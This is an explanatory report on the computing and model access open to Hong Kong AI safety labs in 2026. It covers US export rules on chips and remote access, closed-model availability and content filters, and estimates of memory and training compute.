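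On November 30, the partners announced the launch and an alliance of more than ten organizations, including PolyU. Sing Tao Daily's *香港首個國產智算樞紐啟航 科技園與商湯成立生態聯盟* (2026) reports that SenseTime will pay for, install and run the equipment, with Huawei as an important partner. SenseTime claims that its system offers 1.25 times the value for money of mainstream foreign ones, but the report does not name the chips being compared. It also omits the first stage's capacity, prices and terms for universities, which a lab would need before it could plan an experiment around the center.

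The government is planning an even larger project at Sandy Ridge, near the mainland border, where it expects 180,000 petaFLOPS by 2032, 36 times Hong Kong's current total. The government has not said which chips it will use, and a total for different chips may combine speeds measured for different kinds of arithmetic.

The services that the Science Park center sells will matter as much as its size. SenseTime's chief executive, Xu Li, said users around the world could reach models developed in the mainland through the center, and much of the company's business is selling tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. A safety lab could use such a service to test a model's answers, but it would have to rent the chips to do anything more.

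A lab that rents Huawei's Ascend chips would have to adapt its software. Most research code for language models uses PyTorch, a free toolkit that runs on Nvidia GPUs through Nvidia's CUDA software. Huawei has an equivalent called CANN and an adapter that connects PyTorch to Ascend chips. Code that uses only PyTorch's standard functions may need few changes, but many labs also use add-ons written directly for CUDA, for example to save memory during fine-tuning, and these need a separate version for each kind of chip. A lab repeating someone else's experiment also has to check that any difference in the results doesn't come from the conversion. For a group of three or four doctoral students, a few weeks of this work could cost more than renting a node of H800s.

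Huawei's chips also carry a legal risk, since BIS believes that production of the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D probably broke US export rules. Its May 2025 guidance cited General Prohibition Ten, the EAR's ban on knowingly dealing in items involved in a violation. The ban covers use as well as purchase, so renting an Ascend chip might carry the same risk. BIS said it did not intend to act against people who obtained a chip only to analyze its technical capabilities, which is different from running safety experiments on a language model.

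BIS can revise or withdraw guidance without changing its regulations, so a university should check the current guidance before it commits to Ascend hardware. The prohibition would still apply if BIS withdrew its official warning. The guidance predates the chips in the Atlas 950, the Huawei system shown at the November launch, but the same reasoning would apply to them if Huawei had them made with US tools and without the necessary license.

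A lab that uses only local money and equipment might decide to accept the risk. The decision is harder for a university that wants to apply for H200s, because it would be asking BIS to trust its account of who uses its computers and how, while using chips that BIS considers illegally made.

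## Can Hong Kong researchers use chips and models hosted abroad?

A Hong Kong university can rent advanced American chips in a foreign data center without a license of its own, including the B200, which it has almost no chance of importing. Since November 19, 2026, the data center may need a license if it supplies customers from China with more computing power than about 760 H100s. One lab needs far less than that, but a cautious provider might still turn it away. Company policy is the main obstacle to using closed models. US export law does not stop researchers in Hong Kong from putting questions to GPT or Claude, but OpenAI and Anthropic have not sold to the city, so researchers mostly use closed models through Microsoft or their own university.

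### Renting was legal when buying was not

In January 2009, long before the chip rules, BIS issued an advisory opinion that providing computing power through a cloud is not subject to the EAR. It reaffirmed this in 2014. The law firm Wiley describes both opinions in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) and concludes that, until November 2026, US export controls did not bar data centers from giving remote access to users in places where exporting the chips themselves would have required a license.

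The difference between owning chips abroad and renting them became especially sharp in May 2026, when BIS said that exporters needed a license to send AI chips to the foreign branches of Chinese companies (Bloomberg Law, *US Moves to Close AI Chip Loophole for China Firms Abroad*, 2026). This had been in some doubt since a year earlier, when BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips from the last days of the Biden administration. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau* (2026) explains that the requirement was older than the Diffusion Rule and did not depend on it. In the summer of 2026, a supplier therefore needed a license to deliver eight H100s to a Hong Kong university's rack in Tokyo, but the university could rent the same GPUs from a Japanese company there.

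One exception came in May 2025, when BIS warned that suppliers might need a license if they knew a cloud company would use their chips to train models for Chinese weapons or military intelligence programs. This posed little risk to an ordinary university lab, but data centers may face more. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS made several "contestable" assertions in its November 2026 rule about whether earlier services for Chinese companies were legal.

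Congress has also tried to close the gap with the Remote Access Security Act, which would amend the Export Control Reform Act so that BIS could regulate remote access to a controlled chip much as it regulates a shipment of one. The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026 and sent it to the Senate. The House had passed an earlier version in September 2024, but the Senate did not act on it.

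BIS does not need such a law for its November rule, because the rule still regulates the movement of chips and what their owners do with them. The law would let BIS require a license for access to a chip, even one that had never left the United States. BIS could also set a much lower threshold, so the bill could matter more to a small lab than the rule now in force.

### What the large clouds offer

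Amazon, Microsoft and Google all have data centers in Hong Kong, but these are of little use for work on large models. The chip rules depend on where the chips are going, so an American cloud company needs a license to install H100s in Hong Kong, just as a university's supplier does. In 2025 the only GPU Google listed for its Hong Kong region was Nvidia's T4, which Amazon and Microsoft also offered there. The T4 dates from 2018 and has 16 GB of memory, less than the gaming cards in many university labs.

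A customer in Hong Kong can usually choose a cloud region elsewhere. The same companies rent out H100s and newer chips in the United States, Japan and other countries, and the distance hardly matters for a job that runs for hours. But the customer may first have to pass the provider's own checks. New accounts often have a quota of zero for the largest GPU servers, and the provider can ask what the customer wants them for before raising it.

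Large clouds charge more per hour than Hong Kong's public services, but they rent servers for shorter periods. After a price cut in June 2025, Amazon charged about US$55 an hour for a server with eight H100s in its main US regions, or nearly US$7 per GPU-hour. Eight H800s at Science Park cost HKD 115,200 a month, about US$14,800. At those prices, Amazon is cheaper for a lab that needs a server for less than about 270 hours a month. A five-hour experiment would cost US$275 at Amazon, while Science Park's shortest rental, a full day, would cost almost US$1,500.

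The main advantage of renting abroad is the choice of chips. A lab that rents in Tokyo can use a B200 for an afternoon. Rented machines also have ordinary internet access, so the lab's programs can call outside models during an experiment, which they cannot normally do at the AISC.

### How the November 2026 rule works

BIS issued the new control, section 744.24 of the EAR, to stop companies from getting around the limits on shipments by using data centers in third countries. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed the work and wrote the rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). A license is necessary when three things are true:

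- Someone exports, reexports or transfers advanced AI chips, computers that contain them, or related software and technology.
- That person knows that the items are for a data center that will provide more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing power, directly or indirectly, to or for customers covered by the rule.
- Those customers have their headquarters, or their ultimate parent company's headquarters, in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country, which includes Hong Kong as part of China.

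Under the EAR, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a chip seller cannot protect itself by not asking. BIS expects sellers and data centers to check who owns their customers. Renting through a reseller does not exempt a covered customer, because the rules also apply to indirect access.

The headquarters test depends on the organization, not on the user's nationality or location. A student from Hong Kong who works on the University of Tokyo's account is using a Japanese customer's allocation. But a Hong Kong university's branch in Tokyo is still part of an organization headquartered in Hong Kong.

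The usual allowance for foreign products with a small share of US content does not apply. Morrison Foerster describes the control as "see-through", meaning that a covered American chip stays covered after a foreign manufacturer builds it into a larger machine. The control also applies to whoever has the chips now, even if they had no part in the original sale.

The chip supplier, not the university, must apply for the license. If an existing data center takes on covered customers above the threshold, its owner or operator must apply. BIS reviews these applications case by case, which is more lenient than the presumption of denial for a B200 shipped to Hong Kong, even though a tenant can run the same experiments on the chip as an owner.

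The license requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that a website shows its users. BIS made this exception because it does not consider these systems the same threat to national security. The exception helps online retailers and social media companies but not a lab that studies language models.

### How much is 12,000,000 TPP?

The H100 has a TPP of about 15,832, so the threshold works out as follows:

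12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s

At eight GPUs to a node, at most 94 full nodes fit under the limit. With newer chips, the same limit allows fewer GPUs.

| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips at the threshold | Nodes of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 4,992 | about 2,400 | 300 |
| Nvidia H100, H800 or H200 | 15,832 | about 760 | 95 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | about 570 | 72 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | about 330 | 42 |

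HKUST's SuperPOD, with 440 H800s, has a TPP of just under 7 million, or 58 percent of the threshold. A lab that rents one node of H100s uses about 127,000 TPP, roughly 1 percent. A job on 96 H100s, equal in number to the SuperPOD's GPU limit for one account, would use 13 percent. If BIS counts each customer separately, safety research at a Hong Kong university is unlikely to reach the threshold.

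TPP measures speed, not the amount of work done. A customer that uses 94 nodes for a year gets far more computing than one that uses 95 nodes for an hour, but only the second is above 12,000,000 TPP. The threshold is therefore easy to check against a contract for a fixed number of servers, but harder to apply to services where thousands of customers share the same GPUs and each uses them for a few seconds at a time.

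BIS adds up the computing power of "linked data centers", so a provider cannot stay below the limit just by dividing its servers among several buildings. Linked data centers are connected so that they can work as one, pooling capacity, shifting jobs among themselves and keeping copies of the same data. Large cloud providers often connect several buildings this way to form one region. Morrison Foerster suggests that these companies consider separating the computing power for covered customers from the rest.

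### Does a public university count as a company?

In its summary of the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) describes the customers as "companies" with headquarters in D:5 countries or Macau, but its more detailed account of section 744.24 refers to "an entity". Hong Kong's public universities are certainly entities, though not companies in the everyday sense. BIS uses "entity" broadly elsewhere, and its Entity List includes several universities.

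A provider should assume that the new control covers Hong Kong universities. The existing control on shipments supports this reading because it applies to "entities" headquartered in D:5 countries, and BIS calls the new control a logical extension of it. The argument for leaving universities out rests mostly on the word "companies" and on the rule's purpose of keeping Chinese companies from training advanced models on rented chips. That argument is too weak for a data center to rely on when the penalty could be losing its chip supply.

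The question would matter little if BIS applied the threshold to each customer, because no university is likely to rent 760 H100s.

### One customer or all of them together?

It is less clear whose computing power BIS adds up. If a data center has ten covered customers, the limit could apply to each customer or to all ten combined. BIS's reference to computing power for "an entity" suggests that it applies to each. Its summary, which refers to significant volumes for "companies", fits the combined reading at least as well. The word "aggregate" could mean the sum over chips or the sum over customers. Morrison Foerster lists the threshold and the way BIS aggregates computing power among the main issues companies should consider commenting on, so the answer was not obvious to specialists when the rule came out.

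The difference could decide whether a small lab gets a server. Suppose a data center in Tokyo rents 752 H100s to Chinese companies, for a total of 11.9 million TPP, and a Hong Kong lab asks for one node of eight GPUs. If BIS counts each customer separately, the node is about 1 percent of the limit and the provider can accept. If BIS counts them together, the node brings the total to 760 GPUs, which is over the limit, and the provider needs a license for its business with all its Chinese customers. The provider would be unwise to take that risk for a few thousand dollars a month.

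Under the second reading, a lab would have the best chance with a provider that has almost no covered customers or already has a license to serve them, and the worst chance with one just below the limit. A lab cannot easily tell from outside which kind of provider it is dealing with, and a provider's status could change when another customer signs a large contract.

Some providers may refuse all customers from D:5 countries, even if BIS counts customers separately. They would otherwise have to check who owns each customer, track its use across linked sites and keep records to show BIS. A university lab brings in little revenue to pay for that work. BIS has therefore given providers a reason to cut off small users, though it did not set out to do so.

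The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could remove most of this risk by stating that it counts each customer separately, or by exempting universities that use less than, say, 1,000,000 TPP. The exemption would allow about 63 H100s, enough for most work with finished models. To check how BIS applies the threshold now, a provider can start with the agency's published FAQ about the rule. BIS is accepting public comments until January 19, 2027, and Hong Kong's universities could submit one together.

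### Existing contracts and data centers in other places

The new rule also affects services that began before it. A data center that was already supplying covered customers above the threshold must get a license by February 17, 2027, 90 days after November 19, 2026, to continue. Those that continue without one may "face future export restrictions", which could leave a provider unable to buy more American chips. A lab with a rental contract that runs past that date should ask the provider whether it needs a license and what happens to stored data if the service stops.

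The control does not seem to cover data centers in the United States. A company that installs chips in Virginia does not export them, reexport them or transfer them within a foreign country, and the Bureau of Industry and Security says the control is meant to regulate computing power in foreign data centers. The phrase "wherever located" in the same document leaves some doubt. Still, a US data center looks like the safest choice for a Hong Kong lab if the provider accepts the lab as a customer.

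Singapore and Malaysia are closer, but renting computing power there has become less certain. Suppliers now need a license to send advanced chips to five countries, including these two, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the US. American cloud companies can therefore keep expanding in Singapore more easily than local ones. This could leave a Hong Kong lab with fewer small providers to choose from, although those providers can keep the chips they already have.

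The wording could even affect the AISC, Cyberport's own computing center, which supplies computing power almost exclusively to Hong Kong organizations. If the center has the equivalent of about 3,000 H800s, most of it in American chips, its total is about 47 million TPP, nearly four times the threshold. Read literally, "wherever located" might mean that Cyberport needs a license by February to continue as before. BIS probably did not intend this, since its announcement concerns third countries. Ignoring the requirement might also have little immediate effect, because Cyberport already needs a license for new H800s or better. But BIS could respond by putting Cyberport on the Entity List, which would affect much more than its supply of GPUs.

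Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's January 2026 rule, a Hong Kong university that owned H200 chips would have to screen remote users itself. If it rented computing power abroad, the data center would do most of that screening.

### Closed models and export law

A researcher who uses a closed model is also using chips in a distant data center, but receives only the model's answers. BIS has long taken the position that a company does not export software by running it on a US server for foreign users, as long as they cannot download the software and receive no code, license key or controlled technology. An ordinary exchange with a chatbot seems to meet these conditions, but an answer containing controlled technical information, such as unpublished details of chip manufacturing, might not.

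The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), or AI Diffusion Rule, controlled the weights of certain advanced closed models. It was meant to stop unlicensed transfers of the models themselves, not to stop people abroad from asking them questions. BIS never enforced it, and the November 2026 rule removed the control list entry for model weights.

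The November rule could affect model services indirectly, because BIS is concerned about chips that run advanced models as well as those that train them. A safety lab's questions take up a tiny part of a provider's capacity, but if BIS adds up the usage of all covered customers, a provider with many Chinese users would have to estimate how many GPUs it uses to serve them. That is difficult when each GPU handles requests from dozens of customers at once.

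### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google allow

The companies decide where to sell, and their policies are stricter than export law. They can change these policies at any time, so a lab has to check the current lists before it designs a study. The table gives the policies as of late 2025.

| Company | Direct access from Hong Kong | Access through a cloud company |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Not offered | Through Microsoft's Azure, for eligible organizations |
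| Anthropic | Not offered | Anthropic's regional limits still apply |
| Google | Gemini's standard service for developers not offered | Gemini through Google Cloud's Vertex AI |

OpenAI left Hong Kong off its list of supported places from the start, but for some time it did not block everyone there who had an account. In June 2024 it told developers that it would take further steps to block traffic from unsupported places, starting on July 9. A lab whose experiments relied on such an account could therefore lose access halfway through a project, although US law had not changed.

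In September 2025, Anthropic tightened its terms to exclude organizations more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in unsupported places such as China, wherever the organizations operate. It cited legal, regulatory and security risks. The change mainly concerned foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. A Hong Kong university was already excluded by its location, but the ownership test could also exclude a company it set up in London.

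Google left Hong Kong off the list of supported regions for the Gemini API, the service that most independent developers use, but offered Gemini to Google Cloud's business customers in the city. A university with a Google Cloud contract could therefore use a model that its students could not get by signing up on their own.

A researcher who hides their location to open an account breaks the company's terms, which is different from breaking the EAR. The company usually responds by closing the account. Hiding one's location is still a serious problem for research, because other people cannot properly repeat an experiment that depends on an account the researcher was not allowed to have. A university ethics committee or a journal might also object.

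The most practical lawful way for Hong Kong researchers to use Claude is probably to work with a co-author in a supported country. The co-author runs the questions on their own institution's account and shares the answers, while the researchers in Hong Kong help design the test and analyze the results. The Hong Kong team would need Anthropic's permission to log in to the account themselves. This arrangement works well for a fixed list of questions but slows down a study in which the team must read each answer before writing the next question.

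Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, sell access to their models to customers in Hong Kong. A lab can test these models directly and compare them with open-weight models on its own GPUs. But to learn how the leading American closed models fail, it needs access to those models.

A change in US policy on Hong Kong would not necessarily give its researchers access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Both companies could continue to refuse customers there even if the president found that the city had regained its autonomy and BIS restored its separate treatment. They could also accept Hong Kong universities without waiting for BIS.

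### Access through Microsoft and the universities

Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud under its own contracts. When OpenAI blocked direct traffic from Hong Kong in 2024, Microsoft continued to serve eligible customers there. An organization opens an Azure account, chooses a model and a region, and receives an address and a key that its programs use to send questions. The model runs in one of Microsoft's data centers, normally outside Hong Kong.

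Azure does not always offer the same models as OpenAI, or offer them on the same terms. Microsoft has required a separate application for some of the newest models, and it limits how much text each customer can process per minute. But customers can often choose a dated version of a model and keep using it until Microsoft retires it. This is valuable for safety research, because an unannounced update during a study could make earlier and later results impossible to compare.

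Most researchers and students do not need their own Azure contract, because their university provides a gateway. HKUST introduced one based on Azure in 2023, and HKU and HKBU soon had similar services. The university pays the provider, and its members log in with their campus accounts. The first gateways offered mainly OpenAI's models, and some later added Gemini and open-weight models such as Llama and DeepSeek.

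A university's gateway may include a web page for chatting and an API, which lets a program send questions and record the answers. The difference between them matters more to a safety lab than the number of models. The chat page is fine for exploring how a model behaves, but not for asking it thousands of questions in a controlled way. The university may also add hidden instructions to the chat, for instance to make the model act as a study assistant, so its answers may differ from those of the unmodified model. Not every university gives every member access to an API.

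Quotas can be a bigger obstacle than the model list. HKU at first allowed each student only 20 prompts a month. Universities have generally raised their limits since, but they still set them with coursework in mind. Suppose a lab uses a closed model to judge 10,000 answers, and each judgment takes 1,200 tokens for the question, answer and instructions. That comes to 12 million tokens. A researcher allowed one million tokens a month would need a year to finish, while a paid Azure account with a limit of 100,000 tokens a minute could process that many in two hours. At an illustrative price of US$2 per million tokens, the work might cost only US$24.

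A lab that does this regularly should therefore ask its university for an account billed to the research grant. Most public gateway pages are written for teaching, so the central computing office is usually the best place to ask.

### What content filters do to a safety test

Azure normally filters both the user's question and the model's answer for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. By default, it blocks text it rates medium or high in severity. It also checks for attempts to get around the model's safety training. If the filter blocks a question, the model never receives it, and the program gets an error message instead of an answer.

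This filtering is a reasonable safeguard for ordinary users, but it makes some safety results hard to interpret. If a lab sends 1,000 harmful requests through its university's gateway, the filter might stop 600, and the model might refuse 300 of the rest and comply with 100. The system would then have given harmful answers to 10 percent of all the requests, while the model would have complied with 25 percent of the 400 it received. Even the 25 percent figure may not measure the model fairly, because the filter probably removed the most obviously harmful requests, which the model might have refused anyway.

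Either figure is acceptable if the lab explains what it measured. A study of how safe a deployed product is should include the filter, because real users face it too, while a study of how well the model's own training works should exclude it. Recording the filter's error messages as refusals by the model would be a serious mistake, because it would make the model look much safer than it is. It would also make for an unfair comparison with an open-weight model that the lab runs on its own GPUs without a filter.

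Microsoft lets customers adjust the filter within limits, but they need the company's approval to turn it off completely. A well-known lab with a clear research plan has some chance of approval, while a student on a shared gateway has almost none. The university may also have added its own filter, so the lab should ask what software sits between its program and the model.

Filters interfere less when the closed model is only the judge. But the judge still has to read harmful text, so Azure may block the answers the lab most needs to score. If the lab drops those answers, it will underestimate how often the tested model caused harm. It could instead have people score them, or give them to an open-weight judge on its own hardware.

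Microsoft also monitors for abuse. It can store suspicious exchanges for up to 30 days, pass them to human reviewers, and suspend an account that breaks its rules. Thousands of harmful test questions from a safety lab can look like abuse. If the lab sends them through the university's shared account, Microsoft could suspend a service that the whole campus uses for teaching. The lab should have a separate account and get written permission from both the university and Microsoft before it starts testing.

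## What size of model can this hardware run, fine-tune or train?

HKUST's SuperPOD can run any of the leading open-weight models of 2026. An account's full quota of 96 H800s has enough memory to fine-tune every parameter of a model with about 360 billion of them. But the same GPUs can train a model of only about 9 billion parameters from scratch in three days, the longest job HKUST allows. Memory limits the size of model they can run or fine-tune, while training from scratch depends mostly on arithmetic speed.

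### Running a finished model

The GPU memory that a model's parameters take up is:

memory = parameters × bytes per parameter

A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 GB at 16 bits (2 bytes) per parameter, so it needs two 80 GB cards. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters, which take up 671 GB at 8 bits each. One H800 node has 640 GB, so a lab would need a second node.

The model also needs memory for the text it is processing. It stores intermediate results for every token in the KV cache so that it doesn't have to recalculate them for each new word. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) gives the cache size per token as 70 KB for DeepSeek-V3, 327 KB for Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B and 516 KB for Meta's Llama-3.1 405B. Qwen-2.5 72B takes up 144 GB at 16 bits, which leaves 16 GB free on two H800s. That is enough for about 49,000 tokens, such as 49 simultaneous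 conversations of 1,000 tokens each, but not for one document of 100,000 tokens, which needs 33 GB.

Newer designs need much less cache. With an input of a million tokens, DeepSeek's V4-Pro needs a tenth as much as the earlier V3.2, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

Quantization, storing each parameter with fewer bits, saves the most memory. At 4 bits per parameter, a model with 70 billion parameters shrinks from 140 GB to about 35 GB and fits on a single 48 GB workstation card, such as the RTX 5880, which needs no export license. DeepSeek-V3 shrinks to about 336 GB, little more than half a node's memory.

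Rounding can change a model's answers, so a lab that quantizes a model itself should compare a sample of the quantized model's answers with the original's. This matters less for some recent models, because their makers trained them to work at 4 bits. On an H800, 4-bit storage saves memory but does not speed up the arithmetic, since the chip has no 4-bit arithmetic units.

DeepSeek-V3 is a "mixture of experts", a model that uses only a few of its many parts to process each token. It uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters per token, so it needs less arithmetic than a conventional 70-billion-parameter model but almost ten times the memory. Most of the largest open-weight models now use this design, which suits a lab with plenty of memory but little computing speed.

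Some of that memory can be ordinary computer memory. Zhao and colleagues note that a server costing about US$10,000, with one consumer GPU, can run the complete DeepSeek-V3 at nearly 20 tokens per second. At that speed, 10,000 answers of 700 tokens each would take about four days. This is slow, but the server needs none of the chips that BIS restricts most tightly.

Commercial services use far more hardware. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) describes how DeepSeek serves many customers quickly by using groups of 32 H800s to process their input and groups of 144 to generate the answers. A safety lab with a fixed list of questions can manage with two nodes if it waits longer.

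### Fine-tuning

Full fine-tuning, which changes every parameter, takes about eight times as much memory as running the same model at 16 bits. The usual estimate is 16 bytes per parameter, which comes from *ZeRO* (2019), a paper on saving memory in training. *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) still uses it and breaks it down as follows:

- 2 bytes for the parameter itself
- 2 bytes for its gradient, which shows how to change the parameter to reduce the model's error
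- 4 bytes for a more precise copy of the parameter
- 8 bytes for two running averages kept by Adam, the standard method for updating parameters

A model with 70 billion parameters therefore needs 1,120 GB, which would fill the memory of 14 H800s. Training also stores activations, the intermediate results from each layer, which take more memory as the examples get longer. Two nodes, with 1,280 GB, might be enough for short examples, but three or four would leave more room.

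These totals assume that the software divides the 16 bytes among the GPUs rather than keeping a full copy on each. *Dive into Big Model Training* (2022) describes this method and two others that save more memory but slow training. One moves part of the data to the server's ordinary memory, and the other discards activations and recalculates them when needed. Moving data could help on the SuperPOD, where each GPU comes with 224 GB of ordinary memory, nearly three times the GPU's own memory.

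Fine-tuning with low-rank adapters (LoRA) avoids most of this memory use. The lab leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of new ones beside them. For a table in the model with 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, or 67 million numbers, the lab trains two thin tables, one of 8,192 × 16 and one of 16 × 8,192, and adds their product to the original. The thin tables have about 262,000 numbers together, 0.4 percent as many, and only these need the full 16 bytes each.

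| Fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model | Memory before activations |
|---|---|
| All parameters | 1,120 GB |
| Adapters, with the original model at 16 bits | about 145 GB |
| Adapters, with the original model at 4 bits | about 40 GB |

The last version fits on one H800 and perhaps, with short examples, on a 48 GB card. Fine-tuning with adapters is also fast. NVIDIA reports that in a standard industry test, one node of eight H100s fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 this way in just over 28 minutes. It adds that full fine-tuning can give better accuracy. If a lab uses adapters to study how well a model's safety training survives further training, its results may therefore not apply to full fine-tuning.

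### Reinforcement learning and interpretability

In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, a judge scores them, and the software adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. A common arrangement keeps four models in memory: the one being trained, which needs 16 bytes per parameter, a copy that writes the answers, an unchanged original used to limit how far the trained model departs from it, and the judge. If all four are the same size and the last three use 16 bits (2 bytes) per parameter, the total is 22 bytes per parameter. That is 176 GB for a model with 8 billion parameters and 1,540 GB for one with 70 billion.

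With adapters, the 8-billion-parameter version would need only about 50 GB, because it doesn't need a separate copy of the original model: switching the adapter off restores it.

Zhao and colleagues identify the speed of generating answers as a critical bottleneck in this kind of training. Suppose an experiment has 500 rounds of 512 answers each, and one node generates 10,000 tokens per second. Generating all the answers takes about seven hours at 1,000 tokens per answer. It takes 71 hours with a reasoning model that uses 10,000 tokens per answer, which is almost the whole of a three-day job.

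Interpretability research, which studies a model's internal calculations, may need a lot of disk space as well as GPU memory. To record activations at every layer takes:

storage = tokens × layers × width × bytes per number

A model's width is how many numbers it uses to represent a token at each layer. DeepSeek-V3 has 61 layers and a width of about 7,000, so at 2 bytes per number, each token produces about 850 KB of activations. A million tokens take up a few megabytes as text but 850 GB as activations. Each SuperPOD node has about 31 TB of local storage, according to HKUST, which is enough for the activations of about 36 million tokens.

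Labs seldom need to save every activation. Activations from one layer take up 14 KB per token, so 100 million tokens need 1.4 TB. To train a simple classifier that detects, say, whether the model is about to refuse a request, a lab might save activations for only the last token of each of 10,000 questions, which takes less than 9 GB even for all the layers.

### Training from scratch

The arithmetic needed to train a language model is roughly:

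FLOP = 6 × parameters × training tokens

One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of decimal numbers. Training a model takes about six FLOPs per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four. For a mixture-of-experts model, the calculation includes only the parameters active for each token.

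The formula leaves out some of the computation that relates tokens to one another, but the error is usually small. It gives 2,430 billion FLOP per token for Llama-3.1 405B, compared with 2,448 billion in Zhao and colleagues' paper, and 222 billion for DeepSeek-V3, compared with the paper's 250 billion.

GPUs never reach their full advertised speed in training, because they spend time waiting for data and for one another. NVIDIA's engineers reached 904 trillion operations per second on each H100 in a 2024 test that relied heavily on 8-bit arithmetic, or 46 percent of the chip's 8-bit maximum. For a university lab using 16-bit arithmetic, 40 percent is a reasonable assumption. Three days are 259,200 seconds, so 96 H800s can do:

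96 × 989 trillion × 0.4 × 259,200 ≈ 1 × 10²² FLOP

A common rule for getting the best model from a fixed amount of computing is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter. Training then takes 6 × 20 × parameters² FLOP, so 10²² FLOP are enough to train a model with about 9 billion parameters on about 180 billion tokens.

That model would be much weaker than a public one of the same size, because companies now train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. DeepSeek trained V4-Flash on 32 trillion tokens, about 110 for each of its 284 billion parameters. A safety lab would train its own model mainly to control the training data, for example to compare two models that differ only in whether their data included harmful text. It can do this with models of one or two billion parameters and repeat the experiment several times.

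The same formula shows why memory matters more than speed in fine-tuning. Ten thousand examples of 1,000 tokens each make 10 million tokens. For a 70-billion-parameter model, one pass through them takes 4.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, or about 11 minutes on 16 H800s at 40 percent efficiency.

### Could the SuperPOD train GPT-3 within an hour?

HKUST says it expects the SuperPOD to complete "massive AI tasks like GPT-3 training within an hour". GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters. OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens, according to slides published by CUG, a group for supercomputer users. Training it takes about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP by the formula.

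At 40 percent efficiency, all 440 GPUs together do about 1.5 × 10²² FLOP a day, so the job would take 21 days. To finish in an hour, they would have to run at about 200 times their maximum 16-bit speed. Even if faster arithmetic let each H800 match the 904 trillion operations per second of NVIDIA's test, the job would take nine days.

HKUST probably had in mind the GPT-3 benchmark that MLPerf, a set of industry speed tests, introduced in 2023. It uses a model the size of GPT-3 but trains it on only about one billion tokens, a small part of the full data, according to NVIDIA's *Acing the Test*. NVIDIA reports that 512 H100s finished in 64.3 minutes in the first round. A year later, better software had made the same number of GPUs 27 percent faster.

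If the time depends only on the number of GPUs, 440 H100s would have needed about 75 minutes in 2023 and 59 minutes in 2024. The H800's slower links would lengthen both times. HKUST's "within an hour" is therefore close to right if it refers to this benchmark, which HKUST does not name. The wording also resembles a 2023 NVIDIA announcement that 3,584 H100s had completed a "massive GPT-3-based benchmark in just 11 minutes".

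One researcher estimated at the time that full-scale training at the speed of this 11-minute record would take about two days, according to StatNano (2023). Two days on 3,584 GPUs is about 16 days on 440, reasonably close to the 21 days from the formula.

Benchmark results for newer models are likely to be misread in the same way. NVIDIA's *Fastest, Largest, Strongest* reports that the cloud company CoreWeave reached the target for DeepSeek-V3 in 2.02 minutes in the 2026 round of MLPerf, but this too was only a small part of a full training run.

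### When the H800's slower links matter

The H800's slower links (400 GB/s within a node, compared with the H100's 900 GB/s) do not affect a job that runs on one card, or eight separate jobs on eight cards. When several cards work together, the effect depends on how often they exchange data and how much they calculate in between.

In full fine-tuning of an 8-billion-parameter model on one node, each card works on different examples, and after every step the cards combine their gradients, which take up 16 GB on each card. With the usual method, each card sends and receives about 28 GB. Zhao and colleagues put the usable speed of the H800's links at about 160 GB/s in each direction, so the exchange takes about 0.18 seconds. On H100s it would take about 0.08 seconds if their links are equally efficient.

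If each step covers 500,000 tokens, the calculation takes about eight seconds, and the slower links add about 1 percent to the time. With 20,000 tokens per step, the calculation takes 0.3 seconds, and the same delay adds about a quarter. A lab can reduce the proportion of time lost by processing more examples before each exchange, though this can also change how the model learns.

The links between cards matter most in tensor parallelism, which splits each layer's calculations across several cards, so the cards must exchange results at every layer. DeepSeek avoided this method when it trained V3 on 2,048 H800s. It placed different layers on different cards and scheduled the work so that calculation and data transfer overlapped. It also limited each token to experts on at most four nodes, which reduced traffic between nodes. Even so, DeepSeek had to set aside up to 20 processing units on each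 chip to manage the transfers.

This took skilled engineers a great deal of work, and few university labs could do the same. Most don't need to, because most of their experiments fit in a few nodes. Beyond one node, the 50 GB/s network is usually the tighter limit, and a lab with H100s would face it too.

### Comparison with the largest models of 2026

The SuperPOD is much too small to train a model like those of the leading AI companies. The times in the table assume 40 percent efficiency and sole use of all 440 GPUs.

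| Training run | FLOP | Time on the SuperPOD |
|---|---|---|
| A 9-billion-parameter model on 180 billion tokens | 1 × 10²² | 16 hours |
| GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 21 days |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 5.5 months |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 21 months |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 91 years |
| A frontier model of 2026 | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | about 240 years |

The DeepSeek figures come from applying the formula to the parameters active for each token. The figure for Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's xAI, comes from Epoch AI, a research group that lists its training run as the largest known. The last row is less certain because it comes from a forum post, *model size scaling in 2023 2031*, and the companies don't publish these numbers. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power used for frontier models has grown about fivefold each year since 2020, so a cluster that stays the same size falls behind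 quickly.

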